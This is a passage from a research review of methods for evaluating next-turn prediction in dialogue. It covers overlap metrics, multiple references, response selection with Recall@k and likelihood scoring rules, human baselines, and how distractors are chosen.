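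The paper's text ranks the overlap metrics above the model judges, which doesn't match its own results. For content, a judge that answered yes or no had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, higher than any version of ROUGE. The other three judges scored between 0.23 and 0.28. The lowest score came from a prompt that asked whether "the continuation" seemed natural and human, rather than whether the two turns had the same content. The prompt also put the label "Continuation" next to the writer's turn, so the judge may have been grading the wrong text. The 0.23 is therefore poor evidence of how well a language model can compare two turns.

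The ranking of the metrics also changes between datasets. Subasic and colleagues collected the same kinds of ratings for conversations from LLM Arena, where people compare chatbots, and Topical-Chat, where two people discuss a set topic. On LLM Arena, ROUGE-1 did better on content than message embeddings (0.49 against 0.41). On Topical-Chat it did worse (0.33 against 0.40), and the yes-or-no judge beat both with 0.57. Chatbots wrote both the reference and the prediction in the LLM Arena items, which may have made their wording more alike. A random forest that combined all the metrics reached 0.63 on UPHELD, but only 0.23 on LLM Arena and 0.32 on Topical-Chat.

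### How much of the gap is rater noise

The UPHELD raters agreed with each other much less than Liu and colleagues' volunteers did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.33 among the UPHELD raters and had a median of about 0.55 among the volunteers.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 0.33 is the correlation between two raters and that researchers compare a metric with the average of five. The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

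$$\frac{5 \times 0.33}{1 + 4 \times 0.33} \approx 0.71$$

and even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.71} \approx 0.84$ with that average. Dividing ROUGE-1's 0.34 by 0.84 gives about 0.40. Kappa isn't really a correlation, so the correction could be off by a fair amount, but it would have to be very far off for noise to explain most of the gap.

Subasic and colleagues found that ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings of content rose from 0.33 over all items to 0.59 where a majority of raters gave the same mark and 0.68 where all five did. Some of that increase must come from removing noisy ratings. But the raters agreed most on the random turns and the rewordings, which are also the easiest to tell apart by counting words. The 0.68 therefore probably overstates how well ROUGE-L separates ordinary predictions.

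Subasic and colleagues defend using similarity to one writer's turn as the target by citing their test of paired GPT-4o replies, which were similar for 93% of UPHELD contexts. The figure was the same when they used only the first turn, where they had expected the conversation to branch most. They think human replies would match even more often because sampling from a model adds randomness, but that seems doubtful given that chatbots produce a narrow range of language.

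### When the system already knows what to say

If free wording is the problem, overlap metrics should work better where the wording is nearly fixed. Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) tested this on systems for finding restaurants in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*. Their models turned instructions such as "inform (food = Chinese)" into sentences such as "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant." The researchers showed raters five sentences for each of 40 instructions, 20 from the DSTC2 dataset and 20 from the Restaurants dataset.

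On DSTC2 and Restaurants, ROUGE-L had Pearson correlations with the ratings of 0.45 and 0.38, and METEOR had higher ones of 0.58 and 0.49. In Liu and colleagues' study, ROUGE-L's correlations were 0.10 for Twitter and 0.06 for Ubuntu. The DSTC2 and Restaurants results are the best evidence for overlap metrics, and they fit the theory well, because the instruction fixes the message and leaves only the phrasing open.

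BLEU's results are harder to interpret. On DSTC2, its Pearson correlations were between 0.46 and 0.58, but its Spearman correlations were all about −0.32. Most of the sentences got the top rating of 5, so a few bad ones with low scores can produce a high Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation depends on tiny differences among the good ones. Sharma and colleagues think the negative values probably arose because DSTC2 has only one reference per instruction. But ROUGE-L and METEOR used the same single reference and had Spearman correlations of about 0.29, so that can't be the whole explanation.

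Several features of the study probably made the metrics look better than they are. One of the five sentences for each instruction was the reference itself, which automatically gets a perfect score on every metric. In DSTC2, the system sentences came from templates, so a model could score well just by learning the template. Sharma and colleagues also dropped 7 of their 18 raters for low agreement.

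The exception also leaves out the difficult part of next-turn prediction, choosing what to say, because these models were told what to say. A model that sees only the context has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant, ask about the price or apologise. UPHELD's dialogues are also about practical tasks, such as cancelling a subscription or fixing a printer, but its models had to choose the content. The correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.34 there, even when the target was likeness to the reference.

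### What extra references buy

Adding references is the more general remedy because it could also work for open conversation. Galley and colleagues tested it with the rated Twitter replies they had collected for ΔBLEU. They compared seven systems in twelve pairs. For each pair, they took batches of 100 replies and checked whether the difference in the two systems' scores correlated with the difference in their human ratings.

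Ordinary BLEU with a single reference had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with human ratings. Adding only the references that people had rated highly raised it to 0.34, and adding all of them raised it to 0.32. ΔBLEU, which weights each reference by its rating, reached 0.48. The 95% intervals for 0.26 and 0.34 overlap considerably. Extra references alone helped only a little, and most of the gain came from people's ratings of the references.

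Collecting that information took many human ratings. Each test item had up to 15 retrieved replies, plus the original message repeated back as if it were a reply, and five people rated each one. The 2,114 test items therefore needed as many as 169,000 ratings, more than the roughly 127,000 that Galley and colleagues needed to compare the systems directly. The extra effort is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the references many times, which is how Galley and colleagues justify it.

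Gupta and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write four extra reference replies for each of the 6,740 contexts in the DailyDialog test set. In a sample, raters judged 92% of the new replies and 95% of the originals appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers then scored each prediction against the reference it matched best.

One example shows how new references can help. A restaurant customer asks for the check, and the model answers, "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you." People rated this answer 5 out of 5 on average, but its BLEU-2 score was only 0.03 when compared with the recorded waiter's reply, which asked how everything was. With the new references, which included "i 'll be right back with it", the score rose to 0.33.

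Across 500 replies, the Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.22 for ROUGE-L, from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2, and from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR. The correlation rose for every metric tested, so the benefit is real, but the new correlations are still low. Even with a Pearson correlation of 0.28, up from 0.14, ROUGE-L scores account for only about 8% of the variation in ratings.

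Using twenty references would probably not fix this. Gupta and colleagues found that the correlations rose sharply up to three to five references, then slowly, and levelled off at about eight. They conclude that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. But if the references covered what people might say, the scores should have come much closer to the ratings. It seems more likely that later references mostly repeated ideas from earlier ones, and that word matching gave low scores to many good replies whose ideas the references already contained.

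Extra references corrected ROUGE-L's ranking of human replies below those of the three models that wrote their own text. With a single reference, the human replies scored 0.168 and the models' replies between 0.185 and 0.209. With several references, the human replies scored 0.350 and the models' about 0.30. But on two metrics based on word vectors, one of the models still scored slightly above the humans even with several references.

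*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) introduced a larger collection, DailyDialog++, with five human-written references for each of 19,071 contexts. The correlation for ROUGE-L rose from 0.23 with one reference to about 0.4 with several. ROUGE-L was tested on separating relevant replies from random ones, which is an easier task than the one behind Gupta and colleagues' 0.22, where raters graded how appropriate each reply was. The paper describes collecting every possible reply as prohibitively expensive, and even five per context meant about 95,000 replies.

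All of these studies measured quality, and extra references help less with measuring fidelity. If a researcher wants to predict what one particular waiter said, replies from four other people are irrelevant. Those replies are more useful for simulating customers or waiters in general, since they are a small sample of what people say in that situation.

### References written by language models

Language models can now easily write plausible references. Lee and colleagues had five models each write one reply to 600 contexts from DailyDialog, then checked the replies by hand and edited any that were incoherent or clumsy. They made the collection to help smaller models give more varied replies, so it is evidence that models can write references, but not that those references improve overlap scoring. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, also used language models to add good and deliberately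 misleading replies to existing data, but they used the replies to train a small model that grades dialogue.

References written by one model would probably lack variety. GPT-4o's two replies had similar content for 74% of open-ended questions, so five replies from one model might contain only two or three ideas. Lee and colleagues used five models for this reason. A chatbot may also score well because it writes like the chatbot that wrote the references, rather than because its replies are good. Measuring fidelity still requires a record of what people said, because a model's guess about what a person would say is what is being tested.

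### Overlap scores for user simulators

Researchers still report overlap scores for user simulators. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people multiple-choice exam questions and had them chat with an assistant to find the answers. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to play the user and compared its opening message with the real user's. When the assistant was also GPT-4o, training raised the average ROUGE score from 0.35 to 0.46 and BLEU from 0.10 to 0.26.

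Overlap is easier to defend here than in open chat because the user has a written exam question to copy from, and in at least a third of the conversations the opening message was nearly the same as that question. The scores also measure fidelity, which is a simulator's purpose. But a simulator could raise its ROUGE score just by learning how often people copy, without learning much about how they behave later in the conversation.

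Chang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on wording. For each question, they compared how often simulated and real users ended up with the right answer. The trained simulator came first on this measure too, with a correlation of 0.63, but the two untrained simulators swapped places. Chang and colleagues' own prompt had a higher ROUGE score than IQA-EVAL, a simulator from earlier work (0.35 against 0.31), but a lower correlation on accuracy (0.41 against 0.50). The same reversal occurred when the assistant was Llama, a weaker model. Two simulators are too few to support a general rule, but they show that a simulator whose wording is closer to real users' doesn't always predict their accuracy better.

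### Single replies and whole systems

Most of these correlations are for single replies, but a weak metric can still rank systems correctly when its random errors average out over many replies. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.2 with quality on single replies, and one model's replies are better than another's by 0.3 standard deviations on average. If the metric's errors are random, it will rank the better model first about 66% of the time with 100 contexts, 91% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with the 6,740 contexts in Gupta and colleagues' test set.

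But overlap metrics also give higher scores to replies made of common words, and a bigger test set doesn't remove that bias. With a single reference, ROUGE-L scored human replies lower than those of three models, even on Gupta and colleagues' whole test set. The averaging argument is much more reliable for comparing two versions of the same model, which probably make similar errors, than for comparing a model that keeps to common words with one that doesn't.

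The studies tested too few systems to show how well overlap metrics rank them. Liu and colleagues collected ratings for three models, and Gupta and colleagues for four. Gupta and colleagues report that the scores correlated much better with average ratings when they used several references instead of one, but they calculated each of those correlations from only five points, one for each model and one for the humans. Galley and colleagues tested seven systems, but five were variants of one translation program and one produced random replies. They compromised on batches of 100 replies because larger batches would have left too few data points. Batching tends to raise correlations, so their 0.26 for ordinary BLEU isn't comparable with the 0.03 that Gupta and colleagues found for single replies.

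The age of the systems also matters, and it could affect the results in either direction. Older models often gave irrelevant replies, and sharing no words with the reference is a fairly good sign of irrelevance. Today's models rarely give irrelevant replies, so an overlap metric has to separate good replies from slightly better ones, which is harder. But today's replies are also longer. The turns that raters judged in UPHELD averaged 245 characters, long enough for many word sequences to match, so the zero scores that undermined BLEU on Twitter should be less common.

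## How response selection works and how well people do it

Response selection avoids comparing the wording of two replies, because the model picks the reference reply from a list instead of writing its own.

### Building and scoring an item

*The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) shows an example item from its collection of Ubuntu help chats. One user asks, "well, can I move the drives?" and another answers, "ah not like that". The reference reply is the first user's next turn, "I guess I could just get an enclosure and copy via USB". The distractor is a random turn from elsewhere in the test set, which recommends the commands "ps ax" and "kill".

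In general, an item has $K$ candidates, made up of the reference reply and $K-1$ distractors. Random turns are the simplest distractors, and all the dialogue studies in this section used them. The model gives each candidate a score and ranks the list from the highest score to the lowest. If $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the reference reply in item $i$ and there are $N$ items, the two usual metrics are

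$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{rank}_i \le k], \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Recall@k is the share of items in which the reference reply is among the top $k$, so Recall@1 is ordinary accuracy. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages a score for each item, which is 1 if the reference comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random guessing among $K$ candidates gives an average Recall@k of $k/K$ and, with ten candidates, an MRR of about 0.29.

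The table gives the Ubuntu results for TF-IDF, which matches words, and for two early neural networks, an RNN and an LSTM.

| Test | Guessing | TF-IDF | RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 candidates, Recall@1 | 50% | 65.9% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| 10 candidates, Recall@1 | 10% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 60.4% |
| 10 candidates, Recall@2 | 20% | 54.5% | 54.7% | 74.5% |
| 10 candidates, Recall@5 | 50% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 92.6% |

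With ten candidates, TF-IDF and the RNN are level on Recall@1, but the RNN is 11 points ahead on Recall@5. Serban and colleagues recommend reporting Recall@$k$ for several values of $k$ because a random distractor may be a reasonable reply. A model that ranks one such distractor above the reference still gets credit on Recall@2.

When replies are short, two candidates may have exactly the same text. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) counts a choice as correct if its text matches the reference reply, since a model that reads only text can't tell the copies apart.

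### From user simulators to the Ubuntu corpus

Dialogue researchers trace the method to 2005, when Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, looked for a way to check whether simulated users behave like real ones. They had 697 conversations between people and automated travel-booking systems. At each user turn in the test data, they gave a simulator the conversation so far and the user's goal, and it predicted what the user would do. The predictions were actions such as "answer no" or "give the departure city", not sentences. They then computed

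$$P = \frac{\text{correctly predicted actions}}{\text{all predicted actions}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correctly predicted actions}}{\text{all actions in the real turn}}$$

In one conversation, the system wrongly takes Oslo as the departure city and asks for the destination. The real user says no and gives the departure city again. If a simulator said no and named a destination, one of its two actions would match one of the user's two, so precision and recall would both be 50%. The best of the three simulators averaged 40% precision and 33% recall on unseen conversations.

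This recall is closer to ROUGE-1, with actions in place of words. It differs from Recall@k because the simulator had no list to choose from. Lowe and colleagues nevertheless described response selection as an adaptation of this method. Both methods compare a prediction with what a real person did at the same point in the conversation. Schatzmann and colleagues also warned that matching single turns isn't enough, since a simulator should reproduce the variety of real users as well as give human-like responses.

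The Ubuntu corpus made response selection practical on a large scale. It has about 930,000 two-person conversations and 100 million words, and a program can turn them into test items without human labelling. Lowe and colleagues didn't test generated replies directly, partly because they thought the models of the time would probably generate poor ones and it was better to start with a task on which progress was possible. Scoring the replies was also a problem. BLEU gave extremely low scores in dialogue, even to reasonable replies. Comparing embeddings would have required a standard set, which didn't exist, and human raters were too slow and expensive.

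The first reason is outdated, since current models write fluent replies, and BERTScore has weakened the objection about embeddings. The objection to BLEU still holds. Selection also stops a model from raising its score by giving the same bland reply every time, because that reply usually isn't among the choices.

### How a language model makes its choice

The LSTM in the Ubuntu tests was built specifically to select replies. It turned the context and a candidate into vectors $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ and computed $\sigma(\mathbf{c}^\top M \mathbf{r} + b)$. The matrix $M$ and the number $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of real and random replies, so its training task closely resembled the test.

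A generative language model can be scored on the same test without such training. For a context $c$ and a candidate $r$, the simplest score is the summed log-likelihood, $S_{\text{sum}} = \log P(r \mid c)$. The model chooses the candidate with the highest score. Because the sum favours short candidates, many researchers use the log-likelihood per token, $S_{\text{token}} = S_{\text{sum}}/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in $r$.

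Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a variant that divides by the number of characters instead. The third rule subtracts the log-likelihood of the candidate without the context:

$$S_{\text{context}} = \log P(r \mid c) - \log P(r)$$

This measures how much more likely the context makes the reply. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argue for a version of this rule because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. "When did this happen?" and "When was this break-in?" ask nearly the same thing, but any probability the model gives to one is unavailable to the other. A good reply in unusual words can therefore score lower than a worse reply in common words. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of $P(r)$ vary wildly without any context, so they estimate it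 after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:".

The fourth rule is letter choice. The prompt shows all the candidates with labels, and the model's choice is the most probable label:

$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_{l \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(l \mid c, r_A, r_B, r_C, r_D)$$

Here the model can compare the candidates, whereas the other rules score each one separately. But the labels and their order can affect the answer. In *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, for example, a small current model tended to choose candidates near the start of the list.

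The four rules can give four different answers. The table shows this for the call about the break-in. Its numbers are invented, except for the reference reply's log-likelihood, which comes from the earlier worked example.

| Candidate | Tokens | Summed | Per token | Without context | Context-corrected | Letter probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. When was this break-in? (reference) | 5 | −5.52 | −1.10 | −16.0 | **10.5** | 0.34 |
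| B. Okay. | 2 | **−3.0** | −1.50 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| C. Please stay on the line and I will transfer your call. | 12 | −9.6 | **−0.80** | −13.0 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| D. Is anyone hurt or injured? | 6 | −6.9 | −1.15 | −13.5 | 6.6 | **0.56** |

"Okay." has the highest sum because it is short. The offer to transfer the call has the best score per token, because most words in a stock phrase are easy to predict once it has begun. The reference reply has the best context-corrected score, since people rarely ask about a break-in unless somebody has mentioned one. With letter choice, the model picks the question about injuries, an acceptable distractor that a model could easily choose if it selects the best reply rather than the real one.

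The context-corrected rule has a theoretical advantage when the distractors are random turns. Suppose that the reference reply comes from the distribution $p(r \mid c)$ and that each distractor comes from the distribution of all turns, $p(r)$. Given the list, the probability that candidate $i$ is the real reply is proportional to

$$p(r_i \mid c)\prod_{j \ne i} p(r_j) \;\propto\; \frac{p(r_i \mid c)}{p(r_i)}$$

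The context-corrected score is the logarithm of that ratio. A model with exactly the right probabilities would therefore get the highest possible Recall@1 with this rule. "Okay." is a likely reply to almost anything, so it is also likely to turn up as a random distractor.

Real models' probabilities aren't exactly right, and many tests don't use random distractors, so no scoring rule is best on every test. Holtzman and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It scored 33.2% with the summed rule, 43.8% per token and 58.0% with their context correction. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right continuation of a passage, the three scores were 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* that letter choice worked best for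 three of four models on items about irony, humour and other indirect language, but the fourth did best when it wrote its own answers. A selection score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the scoring rule.

### How well people choose

Response selection would be a poor test of conversational ability if people couldn't do it. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016), Lowe, Serban and colleagues tested 145 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 8 volunteers from their computer science department who knew Ubuntu's technical terms. The items came from film subtitles, Twitter and the Ubuntu corpus. Each had up to six turns of context, the reference reply and four random distractors, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants marked their best and second-best answers. The table gives their Recall@1 with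 95% confidence intervals, alongside results for the LSTM selector from the Ubuntu work.

| Group | Films | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 65.9% ± 2.4 | 74.1% ± 2.3 | 52.9% ± 2.7 |
| Lab volunteers | 69.7% ± 10 | 88.4% ± 7.0 | 83.8% ± 8.1 |
| Neural model | 50.6% | 66.9% | 66.2% |

The crowd workers' Ubuntu figure leaves out ten who rated their own knowledge of Ubuntu as intermediate or better. Those ten scored 52.0%, no better than the others. The intervals treat every answer as independent, but each person answered 30 or 40 questions, so the intervals are probably too narrow, especially for a group of eight.

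The model scored 15 points below the crowd workers on films and 13 points above them on Ubuntu, so Lowe and colleagues' description of the two as about level is only roughly true on average. The model scored well below the volunteers on all three collections. Whether a model is better than people at Ubuntu chat therefore depends heavily on which people take the test.

More surprisingly, the volunteers missed about 30% of the film items even when the distractors were random turns. Some items are easy, such as one in which a caller says "damone . it 's mark" and only one of the five candidates mentions Mark. But Lowe and colleagues point out that film lines are often short and generic, and the volunteers couldn't see the film or follow its plot. In many items, the context probably doesn't contain enough information to identify the real reply.

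The second choices help separate the possible causes of these errors. When the volunteers missed an item, the reference reply was their second choice about 80% of the time for films and 86% for Twitter. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so most of these errors were choices between two plausible-looking candidates. When crowd workers missed an item, their second choice was right only 32% to 41% of the time, depending on the collection. They often seem to have had little idea of the answer or not to have tried very hard. The volunteers took about 50% longer over the survey, which fits the second explanation. On Ubuntu, the volunteers' second choices were no better than guesses. All the volunteer figures are based on at most a couple of dozen misses per collection.

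The study was partly meant to measure how much it matters that random distractors can be reasonable replies. It doesn't settle this, because nobody asked the participants whether the distractors would have been good replies. An error could be a failure to follow the conversation or a reasonable choice that the answer key counts as wrong. The results do show that models shouldn't be judged against a score of 100%. A score of 70% would match careful human readers on the film items but would be well below the score of people who know the subject on Ubuntu.

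### Graded judgements of plausibility

Response selection treats one candidate as right and the rest as wrong. *Do dialogue representations align with perception?* (Wallbridge, Bell and Lai, 2023) examined whether people judge next turns that way. The study used ten contexts from Switchboard, a collection of casual telephone conversations, each with the real next turn and nine random ones. Participants saw one candidate at a time and rated how plausible it was from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

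In one context, the speakers complain that a place is too noisy to talk over a meal. The real reply, that conversation is half the fun, got an average rating of 4.40. "Mhm" got 4.50, "dear" got 3.83, a remark about whether something is worth the money got 3.40, and one about a freshly cleaned carpet got 1.40. The ratings fall gradually, with no clear line between right and wrong replies. Wallbridge and colleagues conclude that people judge plausibility by degree.

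Averages can't fully prove this about individuals, because an average rating of 3.40 could come from people who all found the remark moderately plausible or from people who disagreed about whether it was fine or absurd. Either way, an answer key with one right reply leaves out much of what people think about the other replies.

When Wallbridge and colleagues took the candidate with the highest average rating as the group's choice, people got seven of the ten items right. With the median rating, they got eight. In the three items missed using the average, the real turn came second, twice behind "mhm" or "yeah". Raters had good reason to find those replies plausible, because they fit almost anywhere. But someone trying to pick out the real turn should discount them for that same reason, as the context-corrected rule does. People might well have scored higher if they had seen the whole list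 and known that the distractors were random.

BERT-FP, a model trained for response selection, got nine of the ten items right, which the paper calls "superhuman". Ten items are far too few to support that claim. The model was right on the three items that people missed and wrong on one that they got right, a difference that could easily be luck. In the paper's other tests on Switchboard, a model with the same design had a Recall@1 of only 67.5%.

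The model's errors also look different from people's. After a question about whether judges should be elected or appointed, it gave the one-word reply "idea" a score of 0.90 and the real reply, which begins "that's true", only 0.18. People rated them 2.80 and 4.60. Over all 100 candidates, though, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings. TurnGPT, a small language model whose likelihoods the researchers used to score the candidates, had correlations between 0.30 and 0.46 in absolute value, depending on the scoring rule, and got only three or four items right.

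Among the selection models that Wallbridge and colleagues trained, those with higher Recall@1 also tended to agree better with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.84. This gives some support for using selection as a rough measure of whether a model recognises plausible turns, but the ratings cover only ten contexts and the models were variants of a few related designs.

### What happens as the list grows

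In both papers, Lowe and colleagues present selection as a step towards generation. In 2015, they noted that choosing from all the utterances ever recorded would be close to generating a reply. In 2016, they wrote that the task "becomes identical to response generation" once the list contains every possible reply.

Picking the most probable reply from a list of every possible reply gives the same result as generating the most probable reply. But such a list brings back the one-to-many problem, because Recall@1 counts only one of the good replies on it as correct. Recall@1 then requires an exact match, which makes it stricter than ROUGE.

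The problem appears long before the list is complete. If a random turn has a 5% chance of being an acceptable reply, the chance that a list contains at least one acceptable distractor is

$$1 - 0.95^{K-1}$$

That is about 19% with five candidates, 37% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. The 5% is invented, and the real figure must vary widely between contexts, but a longer list always makes an unfair item more likely.

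A short list has the opposite weakness, because it can't separate a good model from a much better one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of random turns that a model would rank above the reference reply in a given item. Then, averaging over items,

$$\text{Recall@1} = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\varepsilon)^{K-1}\right]$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand for one model and one in a million for another. With ten candidates, the first model scores 99.1% and the second almost exactly 100%. With 120,000 candidates, the first scores almost 0% and the second 89%.

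Real models' accuracy varies more from item to item. The LSTM in the Ubuntu tests chose the correct response over a single distractor 87.8% of the time. If every item had been equally hard, it would have scored about 31% with ten candidates, but it scored 60.4%. Many items must have been very easy for it and a minority very hard.

*Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that tested much longer lists. The best system on Ubuntu had a Recall@1 of 0.645 with 100 candidates. The same team scored 0.067 with 120,000, which is still about 8,000 times better than guessing, and it probably lost some marks for choosing replies that would have been fine. Another team came first on the long list, so list length can change which system wins as well as how high it scores.

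Response selection tests only how a model ranks the candidates, even when the list is long. A model that gives the reference reply a probability of one in a trillion, and every distractor less than that, gets a perfect selection score but would almost never write the reply itself. Log-likelihood would show this problem. Serban and colleagues argue that a high selection score requires a model to produce human-like output and reproduce most kinds of conversation in the data. That seems too strong for short lists, because people wrote all the candidates and the model doesn't have to produce anything.

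The list also guarantees that a right answer exists. Yoshino and colleagues removed that guarantee in another version of the Ubuntu task by leaving the real reply out of a fifth of the lists and letting systems indicate that no candidate was correct. The leading team's Recall@1 fell from 0.645 to 0.511.

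## Choosing the wrong answers, including by model likelihood

The choice of wrong answers can affect a selection score as much as the number of options. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave models four possible continuations of a counselling conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the real one 91% of the time when the other three came from random conversations, but only 6% of the time when another model had written them.

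### Random turns and similar turns

Random turns are easy to get and seldom happen to be good replies, but they are usually about something else, so a model can often rule them out by topic alone. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which turns open questions into multiple-choice ones, has an extreme example from outside dialogue, in which the question asks for a European country and none of the random distractors is a place.

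A search engine can find replies on the right topic to use as wrong answers. *Learning a Matching Model with Co-teaching for Multi-turn Response Selection* (2019) reports that this was done for the E-commerce Dialogue Corpus. The search engine ranked stored replies by how well they matched the conversation, and the replies it found were treated as wrong. Wrong answers can also be chosen for their resemblance to the reference reply. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022) turned replies into vectors and kept those whose cosine similarity to the reference was between 0.8 and 0.95. The upper limit presumably kept out rewordings of the reference, which would have been right answers.

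Hedayatnia and colleagues used these distractors for training rather than testing. They trained the same BERT-based selector on several kinds of distractor, then tested it on replies from a group of chatbots to the same context, which people had marked as appropriate or not. Its Recall@1 was 0.488 after training on random turns, 0.533 after training on similar turns, and 0.628 after training on chatbot replies that people had rejected. Some of that last gain may come from familiarity, because the same chatbots produced the test replies. Still, training a model to tell a real turn from random ones seems to prepare it poorly for choosing between replies to the same context.

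### Wrong replies written by people

People can write distractors that each have a particular fault, which makes a model's errors easier to diagnose. In *CHARPEVAL*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to write five distractors for each of 2,160 conversations in which a chatbot must answer from a short supplied text. In one conversation, a user who bakes bread in their spare time asks what ingredients they need to get started. The supplied text lists the ingredients of both cake and bread. The table shows how often three models gave each candidate the highest likelihood.

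| Candidate | Example | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reply | Ingredients of bread | 48% | 41% | 10% |
| Wrong fact from the supplied text | Ingredients of cake | 33% | 48% | 61% |
| Fact missing from the supplied text | Bread and water make a simple meal | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Common fact about the right subject | Bread is a staple food | 8% | 6% | 9% |
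| Common fact about another subject | People serve cake at weddings | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Common expression | "The best thing since sliced bread" | 4% | 2% | 13% |

Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The best models scored about 50%, and the base version of Llama 2, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored below chance. The models were all open-weight and from 2023 and 2024, so current models may well do better.

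The annotators wrote the common facts and expressions as distractors for models that favor frequent text. The models sometimes chose these, but they chose the wrong fact from the supplied text far more often, probably because a language model gives high probability to words already in its input, and this distractor repeats them. Given a few solved examples, the base models chose common expressions much less often. Llama 2's rate fell from 13% to 4%, but it still chose the wrong fact from the text 59% of the time.

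Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the models reason poorly over the conversation, but their own comparison casts some doubt on that. In half of the items, the user's last question names bread, so the model doesn't need the earlier turns. Qwen2.5 72B scored 49.3% on that half and 48.7% on the half where it does need them. The gap should have been much larger if most errors came from failing to use the earlier turns. The scoring rule may be part of the problem, since it gives credit for copied words whether or not they answer the question.

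Contradictions show the same weakness more clearly. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) gave a dialogue model a sentence and two possible follow-ups, one of which contradicted the sentence. They counted the follow-up with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. When the other follow-up was neutral, neither following from the sentence nor contradicting it, the model chose the neutral one only 18% of the time, although guessing would give 50%.

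In one example, a speaker says they have worked in real estate for 12 years. The contradictory follow-up is almost identical but says 15. Its perplexity was 3.1, lower than the 3.9 for a consistent rewording. The 18% figure probably makes the model look worse than it is, because a neutral sentence can be unrelated to the first one and therefore unlikely for a good reason. With whole conversations as context, the model chose the neutral candidate 37% of the time.

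Li and colleagues then trained the model to give contradictions a low probability. Afterwards it chose the neutral sentence 78% of the time, while its perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. People rarely contradict themselves in the recorded turns, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the fault or the improvement, but a selection test with contradictory distractors showed both clearly.

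### Wrong replies written by language models

Writing distractors by hand is slow, and a language model can write good ones for exam questions. *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) trained a Llama model to write wrong answers and used them to replace the distractors in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. It tested 21 models on both versions, with and without solved examples. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to get when scores range from near chance to about 80%. Average accuracy was about five points lower with the generated distractors.

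The test also doesn't seem to have been unfair to models from the same family as the one that wrote the wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.1 points, while Qwen and Gemma models of similar size lost 5.9 and 6.6. But an exam question usually has one right answer, so a model that is given this answer can write wrong ones with little risk that they are also right. A model that is given the actual next turn of a conversation can still write a "wrong" reply that would have been acceptable.

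DialToM shows how much harder the task is with conversations. Its conversations are from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade people to give to charity. GPT-4o wrote three false continuations of each conversation, and a profile of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt and knew, and how much they trusted the other person. The model being tested sees the profile but not the conversation, and has to pick the real continuation.

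Twenty-two paid verifiers checked whether each item had exactly one right answer. They checked 1,000 forecasting items, and only 523 passed. (Yadav and colleagues give the rate as 54.3%, the average for the three collections.) Just 34% of the counselling items passed. The verifiers' agreement scores were much lower for the real continuations (0.24 to 0.37) than for the false ones (0.57 to 0.92).

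| Model | Counselling | Emotional support | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% | 11% |
| Mistral 24B | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

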